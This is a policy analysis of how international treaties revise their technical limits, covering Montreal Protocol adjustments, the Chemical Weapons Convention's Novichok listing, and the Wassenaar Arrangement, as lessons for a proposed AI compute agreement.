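States that expect to revise a treaty probably make it easier to revise, which weakens a causal reading of either survey. Laurens and colleagues control for the subject of a treaty, the number of signatories, the depth of its commitments and how differently the signatories vote at the UN. These controls help, but none measures what the negotiators expected. The factor of 14 between agreements with and without a procedure therefore probably overstates the effect of adding one.

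Neither survey measures the update lag. An agreement counts as frequently amended even if each amendment takes ten years to come into force, and an amendment that corrects a definition counts as much as one that bans a product. The surveys also don't count changes that parties make without amending the treaty. The parties to a 1996 convention on sea turtles in the Americas have never amended it, but Laurens and colleagues note that they have supplemented it with numerous resolutions.

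Environmental treaties may also change more readily than agreements that limit a rival's power. Laurens and colleagues chose them partly because environmental science moves quickly and amendments are more common in environmental law than in other branches of law. Bélanger and Morin's collection includes only a few arms agreements, which count as environmental because nuclear tests pollute. One, the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, allows an amendment to bind states that never voted for it but gives a veto to each of the three nuclear powers that wrote the treaty. The African nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty lets an amendment bind all parties once a simple majority has ratified it, but its members had no nuclear weapons to give up when it came into force. An AI agreement modelled on the test ban would give a veto to the states with the largest AI developers.

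## Montreal Protocol adjustments since 1987

The update lag, which the surveys leave out, can be measured for the Montreal Protocol because its parties have had a fast procedure and a slow one in use since 1990. At four meetings they used both. The protocol limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. In 1987 it covered five CFCs, then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, and three halons, used to put out fires. Developing countries that consumed little of these chemicals, known as Article 5 parties, got ten more years than other countries to meet each limit.

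### How Article 2(9) works

Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lets the parties adjust how much of a chemical countries may produce and consume, and from what date. Most adjustments do this. The parties can also adjust a chemical's ozone-depleting potential, the weight that converts a tonne of it into a common unit. In 1995 they lowered the weight for methyl bromide, a soil fumigant, from 0.7 to 0.6. Since the Kigali Amendment of 2016 they have also been able to adjust the equivalent weights for global warming. Article 6 requires the parties to convene expert panels and review the limits at least every four years, and an adjustment has to draw on the panels' findings. The procedure then follows the steps that the invented AI agreement borrowed. A proposal needs six months' notice, and the parties try to reach consensus and vote only as a last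 resort. The adjustment takes effect for every party six months after the depositary, the UN Secretary-General, gives notice of it, unless the parties choose a different date.

The treaty requires the depositary to send notice of adjustments "forthwith" but sets no fixed period. The Secretary-General took 60 days to send out the *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995) and 79 days to send out the *Adjustments* (1997). The adjustments of November 1992 took nearly four months, judging by the effect date in the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). Even without ratification, translation and paperwork can take as long as some of the formal waiting periods.

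Article 2(9) does not let parties opt out of an adjustment, so a government that cannot accept one can only violate it or withdraw from the whole protocol, which takes a year's notice.

### The two voting rules

The 1987 text let two thirds of the parties present and voting adopt an adjustment if they accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. Developing countries' votes added almost nothing toward that half, and the few industrial countries that consumed most of the CFCs could together block any adjustment, however many other parties supported it.

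The Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) records the change from a voting rule that favored large consumers to a double majority of Article 5 parties and other parties, which gave each group a veto. The change was part of a wider bargain in which developing countries also got a fund to pay their costs.

The effect of the double majority has changed as more states have joined. In 1990, when developing countries made up a smaller share of the parties, requiring a separate majority among them gave them real protection. They now make up about three quarters of the 198 parties, and the requirement adds nothing in a full vote. It would take about 74 of them to deny their group's majority, but 67 opponents of any kind are enough to prevent a two-thirds majority. The other group has only about 50 parties, so in a full vote about 25 of them could block a change that the other 173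 parties wanted.

The parties had to change the voting rule by amendment, so for some years the new rule did not apply to all of them. The London Amendment came into force in August 1992, and the Ozone Secretariat's handbook lists only 65 ratifications by the end of July 1993. If the parties had voted on an adjustment in November 1992, they would first have had to settle which majority to use.

### From a 50 per cent cut to a ban on CFCs

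In 1987 the developed countries agreed to freeze CFC consumption at its 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. The last cut would take effect by default unless two thirds of the parties, accounting for two thirds of total consumption, voted to cancel it.

The parties replaced this schedule twice before the first cut was due. The table gives the cuts for developed countries, measured against 1986.

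| Where agreed | First cut | Next cut | Full phase-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 20% from mid-1993 | 50% from mid-1998 | None |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995 | 85% from 1997 | 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% from 1994 | – | 1996 |

The CFC phase-out date agreed in London was a compromise. Thirteen countries, including Australia, Canada and West Germany, signed a separate declaration there that they would end CFC use by 1997, three years earlier. Article 2(11) lets any party go further than the protocol requires. Two years later the parties agreed on a date earlier than 1997.

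The halon phase-out was even faster. The Copenhagen adjustment ended production for developed countries from 1 January 1994, 13 months after the meeting, except for essential uses and some supply to developing countries.

The 1995 adjustments let developing countries phase out CFCs by 2010, ten years after the date in the London schedule, instead of following the Copenhagen dates. An adjustment binds every party but can set different limits for different groups. Without that option, consensus would probably have been much harder to reach.

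### HCFCs, methyl bromide and the later rounds

The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists seven rounds, in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018. After the 1992 round, most of the changes concerned methyl bromide and HCFCs. HCFCs are weaker ozone-destroying chemicals that manufacturers adopted in place of CFCs.

In 1995 the parties required developed countries to end most uses of methyl bromide by 2010. In 1997 they moved that deadline up to 2005 and set a 2015 deadline for developing countries, which had previously faced only a freeze. In 1999 they reduced the extra CFCs that developed countries could still make for developing countries, and required that production to end in 2010.

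The 2007 round was the largest change to HCFC limits. The limits are percentage cuts from each group's baseline.

| | Before 2007 | After 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | 65% by 2010, 90% by 2015, 99.5% by 2020, phase-out in 2030 | 75% by 2010, 90% by 2015, phase-out in 2020 except 0.5% for servicing until 2030 |
| Developing countries | Freeze in 2016, phase-out in 2040 | Freeze in 2013, 10% by 2015, 35% by 2020, 67.5% by 2025, phase-out in 2030 except 2.5% for servicing until 2040 |

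In 2007, developing countries agreed to phase out HCFCs ten years earlier and to meet three intermediate steps that the old schedule had not contained. In return, the parties agreed that money from the protocol's fund would be stable and sufficient to cover the extra costs. The limits also appear in national plans. The New Times' *Govt Targets 80 Percent Cut in Climate-Warming Cooling Gases By 2045* (2026) lists Rwanda's HCFC targets, which match the 2007 schedule exactly.

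The 2018 adjustment, agreed in Quito, loosened a limit by letting developed countries use part of their 0.5 per cent allowance for fire protection and two small specialised uses, as well as for servicing cooling equipment. A fast procedure can therefore relax controls as easily as it tightens them, which matters for any agreement whose members face commercial pressure to loosen them.

The parties have adopted no adjustment since. In July 2025 they considered the 2.5 per cent servicing allowance for developing countries but did not change it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), a record of a preparatory meeting. For the parties to adopt an adjustment at their meeting of 2–6 November 2026, the secretariat would have had to circulate it by early May, but the Bulletin's list of issues for July includes no adjustment. Tehran Times' *Iran urges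 stronger global efforts to safeguard ozone layer* (2026) lists only funding, reviews of implementation and an anniversary as business for the November meeting.

### How long the changes took

The table compares the seven adjustments with the five amendments. Each lag is the time from the last day of the meeting to the date of legal effect, rounded to the nearest month.

| Meeting | Adjustment took effect | Lag (months) | Amendment came into force | Lag (months) |
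|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | March 1991 | 8 | August 1992 | 25 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | September 1993 | 10 | June 1994 | 19 |
| Vienna, December 1995 | August 1996 (methyl bromide: January 1997) | 8 (13) | – | – |
| Montreal, September 1997 | June 1998 | 9 | November 1999 | 26 |
| Beijing, December 1999 | July 2000 | 8 | February 2002 | 27 |
| Montreal, September 2007 | May 2008 | 8 | – | – |
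| Kigali, October 2016 | – | – | January 2019 | 27 |
| Quito, November 2018 | June 2019 | 7 | – | – |

Adjustments took effect in seven to ten months and amendments in 19 to 27, excluding the methyl bromide date that the parties chose themselves. The four meetings that adopted both allow the best comparison, because the same governments agreed both texts in the same week. In each case, the adjustment took effect 9 to 19 months before the amendment.

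These lags leave out the notice period, so the update lag, which starts with the formal proposal, is at least six months longer. In March 2007, nine countries including the United States, Argentina and Micronesia made proposals on HCFCs, and the adjustment took effect 14 months later. Adding six months to each of the seven rounds gives minimum update lags of 13 to 16 months.

The amendments needed only 20 ratifications to enter into force, and would have taken longer with a higher threshold. Even so, four of the five entered into force later than the earliest date their text allowed, the Beijing Amendment by more than a year. Full ratification took far longer. The first four amendments now have 197 ratifications each, a total they reached about 15 years after the Beijing meeting. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions* page lists a decision about ratification at every yearly meeting from 1991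 to 2014.

The time saved mattered in 1992. The adjustment took effect three months before the halon ban and the 75 per cent CFC cut began on 1 January 1994. An amendment adopted at the same meeting came into force only in June 1994, so a halon ban made by amendment would have started late and left out most parties. Speed mattered less in 2007 because the first new deadline was 2010, which an amendment at the usual pace would just have met. The larger gain that year was that the new limits bound China and India, which had large and growing HCFC industries, without requiring them to ratify anything.

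In the University of Oregon's database, a note on the notice of the 1997 adjustments describes them as not in force for the United States. Article 2(9) allows no such exception, and the note probably refers to the amendment in the same notice, which the United States did not ratify until 2003.

### What an adjustment cannot do

An adjustment cannot bring a new chemical under the protocol's controls. Under Article 2(10), the parties must do that through the amendment procedure of the protocol's parent treaty, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (1985). They also needed amendments to create the Multilateral Fund, require import and export licences, and extend trade restrictions.

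The 1987 text was less clear about whether adding a substance required ratification. Under one subparagraph, a decision to add a substance would take effect once two thirds of the parties voting had accepted it. Read alone, this would have allowed a majority to add chemicals without ratification, but the same article also referred to the ordinary amendment procedure. The London Amendment deleted the subparagraph in the same year that the parties first used adjustments.

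Amending the Protocol can be much slower than adjusting it, as with the Kigali Amendment. The amendment covers HFCs, which replaced HCFCs in cooling equipment. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer but trap a great deal of heat. According to The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026), Micronesia and Mauritius first proposed controls in 2009. The parties adopted the amendment in 2016, and it came into force in 2019, almost ten years after the proposal. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*. Iran, Iraq, Qatar and Kazakhstan were among the 22 that had not.

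In July 2026, Lesotho described nitrous oxide as the last ozone-depleting substance outside the protocol and asked for more scientific and technical information on it. Lesotho then withdrew the request but said it might return to the subject.

Once a chemical is on the list, however, the parties can tighten its limit repeatedly without another ratification. States that ratified the Copenhagen Amendment in 1994 accepted a freeze on methyl bromide at its 1991 level. By 1997, two rounds of adjustment had replaced the freeze with a phase-out due in 2005. Legislatures that approved the amendment had in effect agreed in advance to limits they could not foresee.

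An adjustment to the limits on methyl bromide has little effect on a state that has never ratified the amendment listing the chemical, because that state has no limit to adjust. The rule that adjustments bind all parties therefore applies fully only to chemicals in the original protocol, or to those whose amendment every party has ratified.

The parties have a third tool, which lets them grant exceptions to the limits on CFCs, halons and methyl bromide. Their yearly meeting can permit essential or critical uses by simple decision, without the six-month wait that follows a depositary's notice. These decisions have weaker legal standing, however, and an American court declined to enforce one on methyl bromide.

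### The assessment panels

Three panels carry out the Article 6 assessments. One covers atmospheric science, another covers the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) covers alternatives to the controlled chemicals and their cost. TEAP matters most for adjustments because it tells governments whether industry could meet an earlier date.

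TEAP has committees on fire suppression, foams, methyl bromide, medical and chemical uses, and refrigeration. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, more than 150 volunteers serve on the panel and its committees, and the two largest committees it describes have 40 members each. The volunteers serve as individuals, not government delegates, though governments nominate many of them and the parties appoint the panel's own members. TEAP told the July 2026 meeting that it struggles to pay for face-to-face meetings and keep up with its workload, and it asked for help balancing its membership by region, sex and age.

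The panels' decisions do not bind the parties. When the parties asked TEAP how much money developing countries would need in 2027–2029, it estimated $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026), but the parties agreed on $695 million. In 2026, TEAP also evaluated a new technology for destroying these chemicals and left the parties to decide whether to approve it.

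The technical panels influence negotiations by making some claims hard to defend. A delegation that says its industry cannot do without a chemical has to answer a report by engineers who have replaced it. This influence depends on the engineers' reputation. Many of them work for companies that make or use the chemicals, since few other people know in detail how to redesign a refrigerator or fumigate a field. Members from industry may overstate the difficulty of a change, or understate it if their employer sells the substitute.

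Methyl bromide caused the most serious disputes. The methyl bromide committee assessed requests for exemptions for particular crops, and growers' incomes depended on the outcome. In 2003 the parties could not agree on the exemptions and had to hold an extraordinary meeting in March 2004. Later that year they revised the committee's working procedures, and in 2012 they adopted conflict-of-interest guidelines for the whole of TEAP. Members must now disclose their interests and may have to stand aside if they have a conflict. The parties have since asked TEAP to explain in its reports how it follows its terms of reference.

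Complaints of bias continue in other forms. In July 2026 the United States described the funding scenarios as "maximalist", and New Zealand complained that earlier overestimates had left large sums unspent. The agreed $695 million includes $335 million carried over from earlier years, which gives these complaints some support. The EU questioned TEAP's treatment of rules on PFAS, a large family of persistent chemicals that includes some halon substitutes, and TEAP replied that it is "policy neutral". TEAP also conceded that its committees might have been biased when it asked them whether they needed restructuring. The concern in these exchanges was that experts tend to favour their own committee or industry, which disclosure forms do little to correct. No one accused a member of taking money.

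### No vote in almost forty years

The parties have apparently never used the two-thirds vote. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that in July 2026 the head of the Ozone Secretariat said a possible upcoming vote would be the first under the protocol. The dispute was about a seat on the committee that examines breaches of the rules, not a chemical. The parties had failed to fill the seat in November 2025 because the group of Eastern European states could not agree on a candidate, and had authorised an extraordinary meeting to settle it.

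The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026) records that Uzbekistan withdrew its candidacy, the group put forward Azerbaijan, and the parties elected all five nominees by acclamation. The meeting lasted 50 minutes. Of the 147 parties represented, 57 had not submitted valid credentials, so a contested vote might have started with a dispute over which parties were entitled to vote.

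The voting rule may have influenced negotiations even though it was unused, as Bélanger and Morin suggest when they write of consensus reached with the likely vote in mind. The adjustments don't settle the question. Developing countries accepted the 2007 acceleration after initial reluctance, but they got a promise of funding at the same time, so it is hard to separate the effect of the funding from that of a possible vote.

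The negotiations over HFCs are evidence against majority voting having a strong effect. Two thirds of the parties voting can adopt an amendment, as they can an adjustment, and well over half supported controls on HFCs years before the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. They still waited until China, India and the Gulf states agreed. A vote would have gained them little, since an outvoted state could refuse to ratify the amendment. An adjustment would have bound those states without ratification, but it would not have made them comply. The supporters needed Chinese and Indian factories to change what they produced, so they would still have had good reason to seek agreement.

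### Other reasons for the protocol's success

The parties have ended 99.5 per cent of the use of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The adjustment procedure can't be the only cause of this reduction.

In the 1980s a small number of chemical companies made nearly all CFCs, and DuPont made about a quarter of them. Governments could therefore limit CFCs at the factory, without policing millions of users. In March 1988, two years before the first adjustment, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Much nitrous oxide, by contrast, comes from fertilised soil on a vast number of farms, and no one has yet formally proposed capping it.

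Substitutes made tighter limits affordable, and the companies subject to those limits expected to sell the substitutes. Where substitutes are poor, the limits have worked less well. Aircraft still rely on halon 1301 to put out fires in engines and cargo holds, more than 30 years after developed countries stopped making it. TEAP's fire committee expects stocks to run out around 2035, give or take four years, while aircraft now in production will need the chemical for at least another 50 years. Countries also kept quarantine and pre-shipment uses of methyl bromide outside the limits. The committee on methyl bromide reports that the amount in the atmosphere has stopped falling as a result.

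Trade rules made it expensive to stay out of the Protocol. Parties had to ban imports of the originally controlled chemicals from non-parties from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. Under the London Amendment, a state that had not accepted the limits on a substance counted as a non-party for that substance, so a country that refused an amendment risked losing its suppliers and customers. That risk probably did more than yearly reminders to bring the first four amendments to 197 ratifications. In 2025 the parties suspended trade in HCFCs between North Korea and other parties, the first time they had used that sanction.

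The Multilateral Fund, created in London, pays developing countries the agreed extra costs of complying. Under the London Amendment, if a developing country reported that it lacked the money to meet its limits, the other parties could not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they had considered the case. Money has remained central to recent rounds. By October 2026 the fund had approved first-stage plans for HFCs in 91 countries, worth $174.5 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), and world production and consumption of HFCs had peaked in 2023. Yet the fund's $695 million for 2027–2029 is well below its record $965 million for the previous three years.

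Concentrated producers, substitutes, trade rules and money explain why governments were willing to agree. They cannot explain why adjustments took effect much sooner than amendments and bound all parties at once, because they applied equally to amendments adopted at the same meetings. The adjustment procedure can explain that difference. It could not produce agreement where the other conditions were missing, and the parties have adopted an adjustment at only seven of their 38 yearly meetings.

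## Changing the Chemical Weapons Convention schedules

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention appear to have changed its lists of chemicals only once since it came into force in 1997, while the parties to the Montreal Protocol have adjusted their limits seven times. The change added a group of nerve agents after an attack in England, and it took effect 600 days after three governments proposed it. It would have taken about 360 days if no state had objected. At least one draft AI agreement cites the procedure as a model, so it matters which steps took the extra time.

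The convention has 193 parties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, implements it. All the parties meet once a year as the Conference of the States Parties, and 41 of them sit on the Executive Council. The Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors.

### The schedules and the general ban

The convention's Annex on Chemicals contains three lists, called schedules, which sort chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them:

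- Schedule 1 covers chemicals that states have made or used as weapons, their close relatives and some of the ingredients for the last stage of production. They have little or no peaceful use. Sarin, VX, mustard gas and ricin are on it.
- Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry makes in modest amounts. One is thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks.
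- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a weapon in the First World War and now a raw material for plastics.

When a chemical is listed, parties must declare facilities and accept inspections, and these duties are strictest for Schedule 1. Parties must also report any transfer of a Schedule 1 chemical, and they may not send Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals to states outside the convention. According to the schedules' opening paragraph, reprinted in OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), the schedules identify chemicals for verification and do not define chemical weapons.

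Article II defines any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. Chlorine is on no schedule, and a waterworks may store tonnes of it, but chlorine in a bomb is a chemical weapon. Article I, as printed in the Irish Treaty Series (2000), commits each party never to develop, produce, stockpile or use such weapons "under any circumstances".

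A chemical missing from the schedules is still banned as a weapon, but it falls outside the inspection and transfer controls that apply to scheduled chemicals. The nerve agent used in the 2018 Salisbury attack was not on any schedule. Using it as a weapon was already illegal, but a laboratory making small amounts of it did not have to declare the work, and inspectors had no reason to make routine visits.

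A compute threshold would probably have no general ban to back it up. In the 60-state AI agreement, a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would stay lawful until the lower threshold took effect, however long that took. The drafters could add a general ban on training systems intended to cause mass casualties. But such a ban, like the general-purpose criterion for chemicals, would depend on intent, and a developer with entirely lawful purposes might still produce a dangerous system.

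### How Article XV works

Article XV limits its fast-track procedure to administrative and technical matters, except that all changes to the schedules go through it, even when the chemical is politically contentious. Any party can propose a change. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate the proposal, and the Council has 90 days from receipt of the proposal to make a recommendation. Parties then have another 90 days to object.

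The Council's recommendation to adopt or reject a proposal stands if no party objects. A single objection sends the proposal to the Conference, where members first try to reach consensus. If they still lack it after a 24-hour pause, they decide by a two-thirds majority of those voting. One state can therefore delay a change, but blocking it takes more than a third of the votes. No party can opt out of an approved change, which takes effect after 180 days unless the Council recommends or the Conference chooses a different period.

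The delay from an objection depends mostly on how soon the Conference next meets, which is normally in late November. An objection on the last permitted day, just after a session, would delay the proposal by about a year, for a total of roughly two years. An objection on the first day, just before a session, could lead to a decision almost at once. The change could then take effect after about nine and a half months, sooner than if nobody had objected, because the parties would not have to wait for the 90-day objection period to end.

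### From Salisbury to The Hague

On 4 March 2018, a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury. On 30 June the same chemical poisoned people in nearby Amesbury, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. The agent was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly developed in secret. Britain blamed Russia, which denied any involvement.

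The most detailed account of what followed at the OPCW is *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022) by Alexander Kelle, who was a policy officer there at the time. According to Kelle, Guatemala raised the possibility of using Article XV on 4 April 2018, and two weeks later Russia itself recommended that the Director-General draft changes to the schedules. Neither step started the procedure, which begins only when a party submits a formal proposal. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted one on 16 October, 226 days after the attack.

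| Date | Step | Days since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The three governments submit their proposal | 0 |
| 14 December 2018 | The Director-General circulates an evaluation | 59 |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends approval | 90 |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects | 175 |
| 27 November 2019 | The Conference adopts the change | 407 |
| 10 December 2019 | The Director-General notifies the parties | 420 |
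| 7 June 2020 | The change takes effect for all parties | 600 |

Most of these dates come from the text of the decision, OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), which refers to the objector only as "a State Party". Kelle identifies the objector as Russia.

The Director-General, the Council and Russia used almost all the time that the treaty allowed them. Russia dissociated itself from the Council's consensus in January without opposing the decision, then objected 85 days later. Without the objection, the change would have taken effect around 11 October 2019, 240 days earlier than it did. Nearly all of that delay was the wait for the Conference's November session. The Conference could also have shortened the final 180 days but did not, although one of the chemicals at issue had already killed someone.

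Russia had meanwhile proposed a rival package of five groups of chemicals on 29 November 2018. The Secretariat found that four met the criteria for Schedule 1 and that the fifth did not. Canada's deputy representative said that Russia refused to remove the fifth (Sanders-Zakre, 2019, *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List*). The Council voted the package down on 25 February 2019, and the Russian embassy blamed "politicized causes". On 9 April, the day of Russia's own objection, Burundi objected to the rejection, and both proposals went to the Conference.

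The four governments and the Secretariat held talks over the summer. On 24 September 2019 Russia submitted a modified proposal without the disputed group, according to OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Russia also wanted to merge the two texts into a single amendment, but the other three governments refused. On 27 November the Conference adopted both texts together by consensus, as separate decisions.

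### What each side wanted listed

The American, Canadian and Dutch proposal listed two broad families of chemicals, each defined by a common core and the range of groups that may be attached to it. Four positions on the core could each hold a group of up to ten carbon atoms. Kelle estimates that this covers about 300 billion possible structures before counting ring-shaped groups.

Russia's entries for the same two families were much narrower, covering seven compounds. Its other three groups were a single further compound, a set of 14 compounds of another type, and two families of carbamates, which are also toxic to the nervous system. The carbamates have no link to the Novichoks and came from patents the US Army obtained in the 1980s. Including them may have made the final bargain easier for Russia to accept.

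A broad family covers variants that nobody has yet made, so a chemist cannot avoid being covered by changing one side group. Russia argued that the families might include substances of fairly low toxicity and that two families might still not be enough. Academic critics thought both proposals might miss some agents. Broad entries are also harder to apply. Kelle points out that a chemist can compare a molecule with a family description, but most officials who enforce the convention are not chemists.

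Only the set of 14 was left out. Kelle reports that these compounds probably break down quickly in water, unlike the agent used in Salisbury. Neither proposal included other compounds that open publications had linked to the Novichoks. After the Conference, the Secretariat combined the two decisions into four new entries, with Russia's seven compounds included in the two broad families.

### How much one case can show

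The Novichok case shows how long one contested change took under intense political attention. No change has yet been adopted simply because no state objected, so the 360-day figure is an estimate based on the treaty's deadlines. Russia was also unusually likely to object, since the proposal followed an attack that the sponsors blamed on it. A proposal about an obscure industrial chemical might have drawn no objection.

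The case shows that a change can bind all 193 parties, including a major power that objected to it. It is less clear why Russia gave way. The voting rule may be part of the reason. In June 2018 a special session of the Conference had voted 82 to 24, over Russian opposition, to have the OPCW identify those responsible for attacks in Syria, so Russia had recent evidence that it could lose a vote. But the Conference also adopted four of Russia's five groups. Either the likely vote or this concession could explain the consensus, and the record does not show which mattered more.

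It is also unclear why nobody proposed a change to Schedule 1 for more than 20 years. Governments may have seen little need, or they may have held back because they expected objections. In that case, 600 days understates how slow the system is, because it leaves out changes that governments wanted but never proposed.

### Declarations and national law

The new limits took effect on 7 June 2020 but did not change what inspectors could see that day. Parties had to report transfers of the new chemicals from then on, but OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) gave them until 2 October 2020, 717 days after the original proposal, to declare laboratories already working with the chemicals. Declarations of past activity were due by 31 March 2021. The convention has no explicit rule on what parties must declare after a change to the schedules,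 so the Secretariat adapted its rules for new and existing facilities.

The guidance also reminded parties to review their own laws and make any changes through their constitutional processes. Canada, one of the three sponsors, took years to do this. Its implementing act contained a copy of the original schedules, which the change would make outdated. Global Affairs Canada's *Government of Canada amends Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* (2020), a news release of 10 March, announced that the government was putting the changes before Parliament, together with a bill to delete the copy and rely on the OPCW's current list.

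That bill (Parliament of Canada, *Bill C-9*) never became law, and the parliamentary session ended in August 2020. The government tried again in June 2022 with another bill (Parliament of Canada, *Bill S-9*). In December 2023 a member of parliament told the House of Commons that the act still lacked the June 2020 list (openparliament.ca, *An Act to amend the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act*). Justice Canada's website dates the act's latest amendment to 20 June 2024, which is probably when the copy was removed.

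Canada also records a later date for the treaty change itself. The Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) lists it as in force for Canada on 5 February 2021, eight months after it took effect on 7 June 2020, and gives no reason. The later date cannot be that of the update to the act, which came later still. It may reflect Canada's practice of leaving a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before the government commits to it, since the pandemic interrupted sittings within days of the March announcement. Article XV does not let parties choose their own dates, so Canada was obliged to the other parties to comply from June 2020.

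### The Scientific Advisory Board

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board is a group of independent experts who advise the Director-General on developments in science and technology. Article XV gives the board no formal part in changing the schedules, so its formal role is weaker than that of the Montreal Protocol's assessment panels. The board prepares reports for the review conferences that the parties hold about every five years, and it answers questions from the Director-General.

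The board considered the Novichoks in 2011, after chemists and former insiders had been writing about them for years, but found nothing it could verify. In May 2018 the Director-General asked it for a detailed review, which it published two months later. The review found that open publications disagreed about the agents' structure and contained no reliable data on toxicity or medical treatment. None of the families it examined had a known commercial use. The board recommended that the parties consider changing the schedules, and the three governments proposed a change about three months later.

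The board also asked governments to share what they knew. According to Kelle, only Russia publicly acknowledged responding, and it sent papers and patents that its officials had cited to suggest that Western states might have invented the agents. Governments with better information had reasons to withhold it, since disclosure could reveal what their own defence laboratories study and might help someone else make the agents. A lack of shared evidence thus seems to have delayed the listing of the Novichoks longer than the steps in Article XV did, and a faster voting procedure would not have produced that evidence.

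### An interpretation instead of a listing

The parties can also agree on how to interpret the convention. They did this for aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as fentanyl and related drugs. The convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including domestic riot control, but it was unclear whether this allowed police to use such aerosols. Russian forces used one in 2002 to end the Moscow theatre siege, in which more than 100 hostages died.

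At the Conference's session of 29 November to 3 December 2021, a majority adopted the understanding that aerosolised use of these chemicals is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. Quinn's *OPCW*, a summary of the meeting, reports that the session included roll-call votes.

The decision restricts a way of using a whole class of chemicals, including drugs that nobody has yet made. Adding particular drugs to Schedule 1 would have missed new compounds with the same effect and caused trouble for hospitals, which use fentanyl every day. The decision also needed no evaluation by the Director-General, no 90-day objection period and no 180-day wait.

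But the decision created no duty to declare stocks and no inspections, and its legal force is less certain than that of a schedule. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a later agreement between the parties counts in interpreting a treaty. A decision that some parties voted against is weaker evidence of such an agreement, and those parties can go on rejecting the interpretation. A change to the schedules binds all parties, including any that voted against it.

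### Since June 2020

There is no sign of another change to the schedules. None of the 28 agenda items for the November 2025 session, listed in OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), is a proposal to change them. TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* lists no such proposal for the session of 23–27 November 2026 either. This is weak evidence, because TASS describes only part of the agenda and a proposal that no state contested would never reach the Conference.

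In August 2020, less than three months after the new entries took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a nerve agent. Analysis for the OPCW found a chemical that was not on any schedule, though it combined features of several of the new entries. Some researchers called for further additions to the schedules. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete, and he recommended that the parties reaffirm the general-purpose criterion at their review conference in May 2023. That conference ended without an agreed report.

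Since the ban covers unlisted chemicals, other governments could still ask Russia to account for the poisoning. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other parties used the convention's clarification procedure to put four questions to Russia. Russia answered with a long set of documents that did not address them, and 55 parties repeated the request in November. A party could also request a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit another party's territory, but none had done so by the time of Kelle's 2022 report.

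At the 2026 session, the British delegation alleged that Navalny was "highly likely killed with epibatidine" in 2024. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero published the speech as *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Epibatidine, a toxin first found in the skin of a South American frog, is not on Schedule 1 either. A proposal to add it might meet a technical objection, because the criteria for Schedule 1 include having little or no peaceful use, and pharmacologists use epibatidine in research on pain and nerve receptors.

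## The Wassenaar Arrangement control lists

Russia's objection delayed the change to the chemical weapons schedules by 240 days. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, the same objection would have blocked the change, because the participants decide everything by consensus. They have still revised their lists at almost every yearly plenary since 1996. Many revisions tidy the wording or drop controls that new technology has made pointless, changes that few governments have a reason to block. New restrictions are harder to agree on, and have become much harder since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

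### A successor to COCOM

The Wassenaar Arrangement is named after a town in the Netherlands. It replaced COCOM, a committee of 17 countries that tried from 1950 to 1994 to keep militarily useful goods away from communist states, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by NTI, a non-profit that works on weapons risks. Russia, one of COCOM's targets, was a founding participant. The 42 participants now also include Ukraine, the United States, India, Turkey and nearly every EU member, but not China.

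Under the *Initial Elements* (1996), the Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document, participants agree to control exports of everything on two lists, one of munitions and one of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each government decides for itself whether to approve a particular sale. France, Russia and Ukraine recorded at the start that they regard the dual-use list only as a reference to help them choose what to control.

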